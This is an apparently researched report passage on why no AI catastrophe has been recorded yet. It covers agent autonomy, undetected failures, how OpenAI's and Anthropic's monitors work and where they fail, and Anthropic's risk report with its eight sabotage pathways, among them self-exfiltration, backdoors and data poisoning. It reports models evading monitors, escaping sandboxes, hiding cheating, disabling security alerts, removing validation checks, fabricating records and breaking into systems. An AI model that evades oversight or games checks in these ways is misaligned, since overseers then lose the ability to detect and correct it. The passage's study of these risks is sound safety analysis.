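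Those figures are already old. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people who use Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic has since made automatic approval the default, according to *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Unless. The post also cites Anthropic's findings that users had been approving 97% of requests, and that human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands while the automatic check caught 89%. The change gives the agent more unsupervised time, but it may also stop more dangerous commands.

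Some companies give agents much more autonomy. Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* reports that coding agents at the advertising group S4 Capital have run unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours. Most of this work is on the company's own software, and S4 is moving more slowly with clients' work.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of AI agents' actions in Anthropic's study of its customers. Around 73% of all the actions seemed to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. That is about 8,000 actions in a sample of just under a million, although some may be minor, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email. The study covers one company's models, relies on Claude's own ratings and doesn't capture checks that customers make later.

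McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in IT and 10% in software engineering, but only 3% in manufacturing. "Scaling" means that a firm has moved beyond pilot projects, regardless of what its agents are permitted to do. A factory where agents order spare parts would therefore count the same as one where they run the production line.

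**Inside AI companies.** Anthropic's 26% figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). Claude "leads" at level 4, where it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic based the ratings on internal work records such as Slack messages. Anthropic found no area of this work at level 5, where the AI would also identify the problem and put the solution into use without human involvement.

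Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A program checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review and passes about 50 to people. Engineers presumably also read some of their own agents' work, but people can't be looking at more than a small part of what so many agents do.

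All of these figures are Anthropic's own. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR concluded people remained in control and most of the gain came from using AI as a research assistant. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Outsiders can't fully check this assessment either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify but argues that publishing the details could help other developers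 speed up.

OpenAI's agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar adds that they often need close supervision because work that looks complete can contain serious mistakes. Even so, OpenAI estimates that its median researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October, up from $1,500 in September. The increase could reflect more agents, longer runs or both.

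### Where the explanation still holds

Limited autonomy is still a good explanation for the absence of catastrophic accidents in hospitals and factories. To kill fifty people in one incident, an agent would probably need control over many patients' treatment or over dangerous machinery. The evidence suggests such control is rare. Agents handling patient records in Anthropic's study mostly followed explicit instructions, and few firms use agents at scale in manufacturing.

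Power grids are harder to assess because none of these studies measured whether operators let agents control them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives good reason to expect caution, but that is only a prediction. The evidence on weapons is just as thin. The AI Futures Project cites $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. These contracts show that the department wants to use the companies' models, but not what the models control. This report's definition of a catastrophe also excludes lawful American military use.

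Limited autonomy explains much less about the absence of a catastrophic cyberattack. Criminals decide how much freedom to give their own agents, and the operators using Cairn let their agents attack for hours. A hospital that is cautious about using agents can still be attacked by someone else's. Misaligned agents do depend on what their operators allow, and for most of the period since ChatGPT's launch, few had the time or access for a long attack. By 2026, some agents in developers' cyber tests had both, and those that attacked Hugging Face had obtained the access themselves.

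Agents have the most autonomy inside the AI companies, where thousands of them work for long periods on the code behind future models. They still lack full autonomy, but an agent could sabotage a safety test or copy a model's weights in the middle of a task that a person had set. If an agent tried to do so and failed, limited autonomy would be a poor explanation for the failure.

These figures may also understate how much agents can affect physical systems. An agent that writes code for a water company might have no access to the pumps, and a survey would count its work as ordinary software engineering. But if engineers installed the code without finding a dangerous fault in it, that fault could still affect the pumps.

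## Failures that went undetected

A dangerous fault in a water company's code could sit there for years without appearing in any count of incidents. According to the detection explanation, the record looks quiet because failures like this have happened and the public doesn't know about them. A failure can be missing from the record in four ways:

- Nobody noticed it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's machine in January 2026, and Anthropic found the transcript only in August.
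- People noticed the damage but didn't trace it to a model. Hugging Face announced its break-in before it knew that the intruders were OpenAI's agents.
- Someone knew and didn't report it. For example, a company might quietly repair a customer's database after its agent had damaged it.
- The failure is latent, meaning that the harm is still to come, as with the fault in the water company's code.

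Each problem needs a different remedy. Better monitoring finds unnoticed failures, but it does nothing about a company that keeps quiet.

### Whether a catastrophe could be missing

A catastrophe would be hard to miss, but investigators could miss a language model's part in it. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a loss above the financial threshold used in this report. The FBI blamed North Korea. No public evidence shows that a language model contributed materially, but if the thieves had used one to write code or impersonate people, investigators might never have found out. A company that runs a chatbot usually has some record of what its users ask, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can delete the only record of its use. Even with complete logs, investigators would have to judge whether the model's help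 had mattered.

Harm can also be too thinly spread for anyone to see a pattern. Suppose hospitals install a faulty update to a prescribing tool, and it recommends the wrong dose of an uncommon drug. At each of sixty hospitals, one patient who was already ill dies. Sixty deaths from one faulty update would arguably be a catastrophe as defined here, though deaths from separate conversations with a chatbot would not. Something similar happened with the painkiller Vioxx, which was on sale for more than five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are so common that a single doctor would have struggled to see the connection.

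Latent failures, which have happened but not yet caused harm, are harder to rule out. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditing agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. The agents have found models removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. In a real hospital, an invented record might hurt nobody until a doctor relied on it. If failures like this have gone unnoticed, the absence of a catastrophe so far would be a poor guide to the next few years.

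In the product model, q is the chance that people notice a catastrophe and trace it to a model. It is probably close to 1 for an accident in which a company's own agent kills fifty people, but it could be well below 1 for an expensive cyberattack by criminals. If q is 0.5, the record still favours a rate of 0.01 catastrophes a year over a rate of one a year, but only by about 4 to 1, compared with 19 to 1 if q is 1.

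### Why missing precursors matter

Precursors are much easier to miss than catastrophes because many of them harm nobody, or only one company. They matter because people use them to judge how near a catastrophe is. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, uses the attack on Hugging Face this way. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) describe the attack as following almost the same course that an attempted AI takeover would. They say it differed mainly in that the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

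Any judgement about how close a catastrophe is depends on which precursors people know about. If agents elsewhere had treated staff as obstacles and nobody had noticed, a catastrophe would be closer than the Hugging Face attack suggests. But if dozens of similar attacks had failed without anyone noticing, the right conclusion might be that such attacks usually stop early.

### Databases, reporting duties and disclosure

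Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor rely heavily on news stories. They are useful for harms that journalists can see, such as fraud using a cloned voice, but they can't include a break-in that a company found in its own logs and never disclosed.

Legal duties reach further into companies, but the deadlines in California and New York start only once the developer knows about an incident, so they don't help with failures nobody has noticed. California's list of critical safety incidents also consists mostly of events that have already done serious harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a company and steals its passwords without injuring anyone might not be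 on the list. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it too defines these largely by harm that has already happened. A developer could therefore obey all these laws and still leave many precursors unreported.

ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and require victims to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These reports could reveal attacks that no AI developer knows about, but a hospital that reports a break-in may not know whether a model helped the attacker.

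The same difficulty affects Britain's existing figures. According to ITPro, the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Criminals may have used AI more, but victims may also have become better at recognising such attacks or more willing to report them.

Developers decide whether to publish most other failures. OpenAI releases some cases under what it calls a misalignment reporting framework. In one, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Outsiders can't tell how many comparable cases OpenAI chose not to publish.

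According to Inc. Russia, AISI told the prime minister in a letter on 30 November that developers increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Governments and independent researchers may therefore learn late what the models can do. AISI intends to draft voluntary standards for monitoring and transparency.

### What OpenAI's monitors cover and miss

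A developer's own monitoring is often the only way to find a failure that harms nobody outside the company. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, explains how the company watches its agents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* sets out the stages:

1. Small, cheap programs look for worrying patterns in the model's internal calculations.
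2. A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the cases that still look suspicious.
4. For sensitive work, the system compares the transcript with other evidence, such as network logs, before it alerts a person.

OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with all internal use of Codex. Urgent alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes when paging is on. But false alarms are too common for OpenAI to page staff about every alert at all hours, so staff can be paged at night only for alerts from frontier training.

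OpenAI improved the system with the Hugging Face incident in mind. When it replayed the incident, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped.

OpenAI reported that an earlier version of the system, built on GPT-5.4, flagged each of the most common problems in less than 1% of traffic from ordinary internal work. These problems were agents getting around restrictions, deceiving people and concealing their uncertainty. OpenAI had seen no sabotage or scheming in real use. The 1% is a loose upper limit, since 1% of the tens of millions of agent sessions the system had reviewed would be at least 100,000.

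It is harder to find out what the monitors miss. OpenAI tests them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic and asks people to try to defeat them. It also sends a random 5% of the activity that the first stage passed on to the second stage anyway. (Frontier training and internal Codex use skip the first stage, so the second stage checks them directly.)

If the second stage found three real failures in a random 5% sample, there would be about 60 in everything the first stage had passed. If it found none, there could still be 59, because a 5% sample would miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.95^59). The estimate also leaves out failures that the second stage doesn't recognise. OpenAI did not publish its monitors' detection rates, and IT Brief UK reports that the company could not yet measure with confidence how often its earlier system missed misbehaviour in real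 traffic.

METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks in July and August. They concluded that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for review may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI had earlier put the share outside its monitoring at less than 0.1%, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the difference suggests that a developer can be badly wrong about how much of its traffic it monitors.

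Leaving 10% of the work unreviewed would matter little if that work were a random sample, since 90 known failures would then imply about 100 in total. It would matter much more if the unreviewed work were unusually risky. METR and Redwood described the exercise as a pilot. They tested the 21 July version of the system, before OpenAI expanded it, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from what they published. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found.

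OpenAI also monitors some of its customers' agents, but doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to its own human reviewers. The monitoring system can pause the conversation, and a business can arrange to receive the alerts. If the business has no duty to publish them, it can know about a failure that is missing from the public record.

### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Monitorability is how well people and programs can catch a model's misbehaviour from its actions and its written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers know little about how well they work. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises a report from May 2026, uses 25 interviews with experts to describe how oversight could weaken. AISI then began tracking the issue in its tests of unreleased models. On 2 December, Taylor,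 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

One such property is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra can, without writing any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't detect steps that the model no longer has to write down.

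AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show how often they would do this in ordinary use.

In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, while earlier models stayed below 15%. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

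Developers have noticed similar changes. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when OpenAI told them that a monitor was watching. OpenAI's latest system card reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects monitoring of reasoning to lose most of its value where it matters, if it hasn't already. But he accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

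Training can make misconduct harder to detect. If a model loses reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping. OpenAI has seen this happen, so it leaves the model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags something during training.

None of this shows that a model has hidden a serious failure in real use. METR found no evidence that OpenAI's agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. However, the findings make a clean log weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. Developers check far more of what their agents write than they used to, but that text is becoming a less complete guide to what the agents are doing.

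### Estimating the incidents that nobody saw

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, can also estimate how many incidents are missing from the record. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks.

Suppose a developer's monitors find 30 incidents in a year and outside researchers find 20, of which 10 are also on the developer's list. The outsiders found a third of the developer's incidents. If they found a third of all incidents too, their 20 are a third of the total:

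total = 30 × 20 / 10 = 60

Together the two groups know of 30 + 20 − 10 = 40 incidents, which leaves 20 of the estimated 60 that neither has seen. Chance alone makes this estimate rough, because the groups could easily have shared 8 incidents, which would have given a total of 75, or 12, which would have given 50.

A larger error arises if the two groups don't search independently, meaning that an incident on one list is more or less likely than other incidents to be on the other. The next table keeps the lists at 30 and 20 incidents and changes only the overlap.

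| Incidents on both lists | Estimated total | Known to at least one group | Estimated number seen by neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 120 | 45 | 75 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 15 | 40 | 35 | 5 |

Say the true total is 60. If the developer tells the researchers about some of its cases, the overlap might rise to 15, and the estimate would fall to 40. The overlap can also be too large without any communication, because both groups notice the most conspicuous incidents. But if the developer looks only at its internal systems and the researchers look mostly at public websites, the overlap might fall to 5, and the estimate would double to 120.

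OpenAI has reported a real overlap of this kind. The earlier version of its monitor flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, as well as others they had not reported. The formula would imply that the monitor missed nothing, but it is more likely that the overlap was perfect because employees mostly report obvious problems, which a monitor also catches easily.

The method can't account for incidents that agents have deliberately hidden from both groups of investigators. Suppose there are 60 incidents that either group could find and another 1,000 that agents have hidden from both. If one group finds 30 and the other finds 20, with 10 in common, the estimate is 60, the same as if the agents had hidden nothing. Adding a third group can expose some kinds of dependence, but it doesn't help if the agents have hidden the incidents from that group as well.

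Simulated attacks are a better way to measure how much hidden misconduct a monitor misses, because the testers know how many attacks they planted. If the monitor catches 45 of 50, it has missed 10% of attacks of that kind. The result applies to real agents only if the testers hide their attacks at least as well as the agents would. Anthropic argues that current models are not yet good at hiding misconduct.

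Undetected precursors don't necessarily mean that a catastrophe is nearer. If 40 precursors are known and none became a catastrophe, the chance that a given precursor becomes one is below about 7%, with 95% confidence. If another 20 went undetected, making 60 in total, the limit falls to about 5%. The upper limit on the expected number of catastrophes from all of them is about three in both cases, because the larger number of precursors offsets the lower risk from each.

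The larger number does affect the choice among the other explanations, because it would mean that agents misbehave, or get past their developers' safeguards, more often than people thought, and that something later in the pathway stops them more reliably. Agents could lack the skill or any reason to do more damage, or the target's own defences could stop them. But the calculation assumes that the unseen precursors resemble the known ones. Any that agents hid on purpose may have come closer to catastrophe than anything in the record.

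## Anthropic's argument from misbehaviour it has not observed

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is the most explicit attempt to work out how much a developer should be reassured by finding no hidden misconduct. One section argues that the company's models are unlikely to have dangerous tendencies that nobody has noticed. It covers the models Anthropic had by 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

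### How the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic first tried this kind of assessment in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the models released by that summer posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In the full text, Anthropic (2025) assessed how much reassurance came, for each pathway, from the model's abilities, its goals and tendencies, Anthropic's chances of catching it, and features of the pathway itself. The evidence was strongly reassuring about harm that required long, reliable and concealed effort, but less so about harm from a one-off action.

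METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Claude Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without Anthropic's tests making this obvious. METR thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities, but that reason gets weaker with each new model.

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. It supported the rating with four general claims, the first of which, according to METR (2026), was that models trained by its current methods were relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, had separate sections on opaque reasoning, keeping secrets and acting carefully, which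 are skills a model would need to misbehave unnoticed. By August, Anthropic led instead with the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

The August report raised the risk rating to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi explains that Anthropic chose the higher rating because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. He points out that these terms have no strict definitions, and he would be inclined to call the risk medium. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he tentatively agrees that the risk is still "low" for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2.

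### The eight pathways

The section concerns a model that has powerful access inside an organisation and uses it to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. It lists eight pathways:

1. The model holds back effort across a wide range of safety research.
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It plants back doors in code to help future misaligned models.
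4. It poisons the training data of future models.
5. It copies its own weights out of the company and runs independently (self-exfiltration).
6. It keeps an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company.
7. It undermines research at other large AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

None of these would be a catastrophe by itself, but each would make a later one more likely. Any of them could therefore have happened already, even though there has been no catastrophe so far.

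### How the argument divides the risk

Anthropic calls a form of misalignment known if there is reason to think it exists, and unknown otherwise. It calls misalignment pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. Misalignment is context-dependent if it appears only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. Anthropic then adds up three kinds of risk:

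covered risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

Each of the three is itself a product:

risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm left after mitigation

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share left after mitigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
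| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No separate claim | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with chance | Low |

The equations are true by definition, as thezvi notes, and he doubts anyone can measure their inputs. The argument therefore depends on eight claims about the factors and what the equations leave out. Only some of these claims concern disposition.

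| Anthropic's claim | Explanation it relies on |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Capability, which is then a reason to reject the detection explanation |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Disposition |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Disposition, if the detection explanation is false |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Disposition and capability |
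| 5. Mitigation is likely to work against known and context-dependent misalignment | Safeguards, and autonomy where customers use models more conservatively |
| 6. Mitigation is somewhat likely to work against unknown pervasive misalignment | Safeguards |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | None, since this claim concerns the scope of the argument |
| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Safeguards, and a shortage of people who want mass harm |

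### Why so much rests on covert ability

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight the company uses to evaluate and control it. In Anthropic's tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to misbehave.

A test in which a human played the model's part gives the claim some support. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. It also reports that the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. Current models have to write such notes, and a model that could plan without them would be much harder to catch.

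If models can't hide severe misalignment, its absence from Anthropic's logs is strong evidence that it doesn't exist. Suppose a severely misaligned model would have been detected by now with 99% probability if it hides badly and 20% probability if it hides well, and that a well-behaved model never causes a false alarm. How strongly a clean record counts against severe misalignment then depends on how likely a misaligned model is to hide well.

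| Chance that a misaligned model hides well | Odds by which a clean record favours a well-behaved model | Chance that a misaligned model with a clean record hides well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 to 1 | 0% |
| 5% | 20 to 1 | 81% |
| 20% | 6 to 1 | 95% |
| 100% | 1.25 to 1 | 100% |

In the second row, the probability that a misaligned model has a clean record is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.8, or about 5%, up from 1%. So even a 5% chance that the model can misbehave covertly makes the clean record about five times weaker as evidence.

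The last column shows why the claims about mitigation weaken at the same time. If a model is misaligned despite its clean record, it is probably good at hiding its misalignment, so Anthropic's monitors will probably also fail to stop it. Multiplying a very low chance of misalignment by a fairly low chance of failed mitigation would understate the risk, because both estimates depend on the same assumption.

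Anthropic accepts much of this. According to thezvi, it acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

thezvi thinks the premise is probably true for now but will become less so. He objects that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert abilities might recognise and fail on purpose. Anthropic makes a similar concession. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports the company's warning that models may understand both their tests and their monitoring better than its researchers think.

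Anthropic knows of some simple ways to disable its monitoring. As a check, it asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the system's most important weaknesses, and neither model mentioned these methods. This is reassuring if the models answered honestly, but a model that was good at hiding things would also leave them out.

The August report also discloses that Anthropic exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure, which thezvi says happened "quite a lot". Such pressure can teach a model to leave misconduct out of its written reasoning, so it weakens the main evidence that the models are bad at hiding things.

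The premise also became outdated within months. It was about the models available in July, and by December AISI had found that several newer models could do more without writing out their reasoning.

### Objections to the other claims about behaviour

Anthropic considers the harm from known misalignment low because, in the cases it has seen, its models seemed to be trying to do well at their assigned tasks. It adds that deliberate slacking is hard to detect and that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's incident with Mythos 5.

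thezvi thinks that Anthropic pays too little attention to harm that a model causes as a side effect. He argues that the failures at OpenAI leading up to the Hugging Face attack mostly did incidental harm, including to the training process, and so to safety research as well. This is a strong objection, because a model doesn't have to want to sabotage research in order to spoil it. In September, Anthropic itself attributed its four breaches partly to recklessness about harm, which could do damage in just this way.

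The claim about unknown pervasive misalignment has four supporting arguments:

- Anthropic has seen no severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. It concludes that such misalignment is unlikely in the new ones.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the misbehaviour was not subtle. Anthropic concludes that hidden misalignment is somewhat unlikely.
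- It thinks the training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have made them misbehave in use without any sign of it during training.
- It thinks its alignment tests would probably have revealed the problem.

Anthropic concludes from these arguments together that such misalignment is "very unlikely", although each alone shows at most that it is "unlikely". Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one, but these could all fail together, because each assumes to some extent that a misaligned model would show signs of its misalignment.

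Anthropic says the Hugging Face incident has made it less confident in the argument from deliberately misaligned models. An experiment in its own report gives another reason for doubt. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward by any available means. When they described a task as a test of reward hacking, the model cheated much less and often wrote in its reasoning that the test called for honesty. When they told it they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating or override the monitor. It seemed well aligned when nothing in the task suggested a reward or a grader. So training can produce a serious fault that looks mild in the tests meant to find it, although these researchers had trained the fault in deliberately and knew to look for it.

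thezvi accepts that Anthropic would probably know about severe pervasive misalignment. His main worry about the alignment tests is that they are least informative about dangerous models, which have the most reason to recognise a test. He adds that a developer tends to improve whatever it knows it will measure. Anthropic had Claude review the risk assessment, and Claude raised this concern too.

For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic uses weaker versions of the same arguments. It also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight pathways, and that current models aren't capable enough. thezvi thinks the conclusion is probably correct, but sees little support for it beyond Anthropic's past experience. The claim about capability is also getting harder to check. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment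 of Model 2 than in its assessments of earlier models, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind. A model could behave well almost everywhere but misbehave when it mattered most, because it was confident that nobody was testing it or that it had a great deal to gain.

### Whether Anthropic would notice and respond

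Anthropic's case for mitigation inside the company is that a model trying to cause harm would probably need many attempts, many of those would happen where monitors can see them, the monitors would catch at least one, and Anthropic would then fix the problem. If monitors have an independent 25% chance of catching each attempt, the probability that they catch at least one of ten is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. If the model makes only one attempt, the probability of catching it is 25%. And if the model can tell where it isn't monitored, all ten attempts may go unseen.

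Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring has gaps that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict. thezvi reports that the second stage of Anthropic's monitoring, which removes false alarms, discarded most of the real cases in two of the company's tests. He also sees a problem with the last two steps, because an attempt at serious harm might look much like the lesser misconduct that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. In that case, catching it once would not be enough.

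Claude's four breaches are the obvious test of whether Anthropic would notice misbehaviour, and it found them only months after the first. But the test runs in which they occurred lacked the usual monitoring, so the delay shows that coverage had a gap, not that the monitors failed. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons also had a large gap. The Next Web reports that for eleven months the blocking filters did not run on about 133 million exchanges from Anthropic's human feedback platforms.

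Anthropic's best reply is its later, wider search, which is good evidence that Claude had not broken into many more companies during tests but much weaker evidence about the eight pathways. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. A model that quietly did poor safety research would not leave such signs.

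The argument from repeated attempts is less useful for harm that can't be undone, such as a model copying itself outside the company. Anthropic thinks it would probably catch and contain such a model before it did catastrophic harm, but thezvi sees no reason to presume that an escaped Model 2 would do little damage. The 2025 pilot had already offered less reassurance about one-off actions.

Anthropic's weakest claim about mitigation is that it is "somewhat likely" to succeed against unknown pervasive misalignment. thezvi disagrees even with this, because unknown pervasive misalignment has by definition escaped detection. The last column of the hiding table supports his objection.

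### What the eight pathways leave out

Anthropic argues that its threat modelling is sufficient because the eight pathways include the most plausible routes it could think of. thezvi replies that a developer's success against dangers it has prepared for is weak evidence that it can handle others. He compares this to testing a program on the examples its designers used to build it. He also finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the report's main threats. Anthropic raised its rating because of cybersecurity incidents, even though the formal argument does not directly cover them.

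Anthropic sets aside deliberately engineered misalignment because a capable back door would be difficult to insert without detection and few people would want the catastrophe that might follow. thezvi objects that someone could corrupt a model for a smaller purpose and accidentally cause much greater harm. In that case, the rarity of people who want a catastrophe would offer little protection.

thezvi considers a catastrophe in the near term unlikely, but he had expected better arguments from Anthropic, and reading these made him slightly less confident that the risk is low. He nevertheless praises the company for disclosing so much that it could have kept private.

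### METR's reviews and the limits of its access

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence it described, but they could not determine from the report alone whether Anthropic's monitors had missed something.

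Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback without altering its conclusions. The veto still matters when counting favourable reviews, because a blocked review would be missing from the count.

METR has had better access at other times. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and other material. For its November 2026 review of the August report's section on automated research, METR saw a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on what was redacted.

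METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is reached when automation doubles the pace of AI progress.

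## Observations that would separate the explanations

METR and Anthropic agree that the risk from the July models was low, but that doesn't show what kept it low. An observation helps identify the cause only if it is more likely under some explanations than others.

### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. As the date approached, people feared that banks, power supplies and air traffic control would all fail at once. Preparations cost an estimated $100 billion in the United States and $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reported hundreds of faults but no serious disruption.

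The economist John Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory". Supporters of the computer repairs said they had worked, and sceptics said there had never been much danger. The quiet day in the United States on 1 January 2000 could not show whether the repairs had been necessary, because a quiet day was likely whether or not they were.

Countries that had prepared little offered a better test. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) reports that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and that Italian repairs covered only critical systems. One British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. But those countries had few failures, and so did small firms and schools that had not prepared. Quiggin concludes that most of the spending was wasted, and that most organisations could have waited and repaired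 whatever broke.

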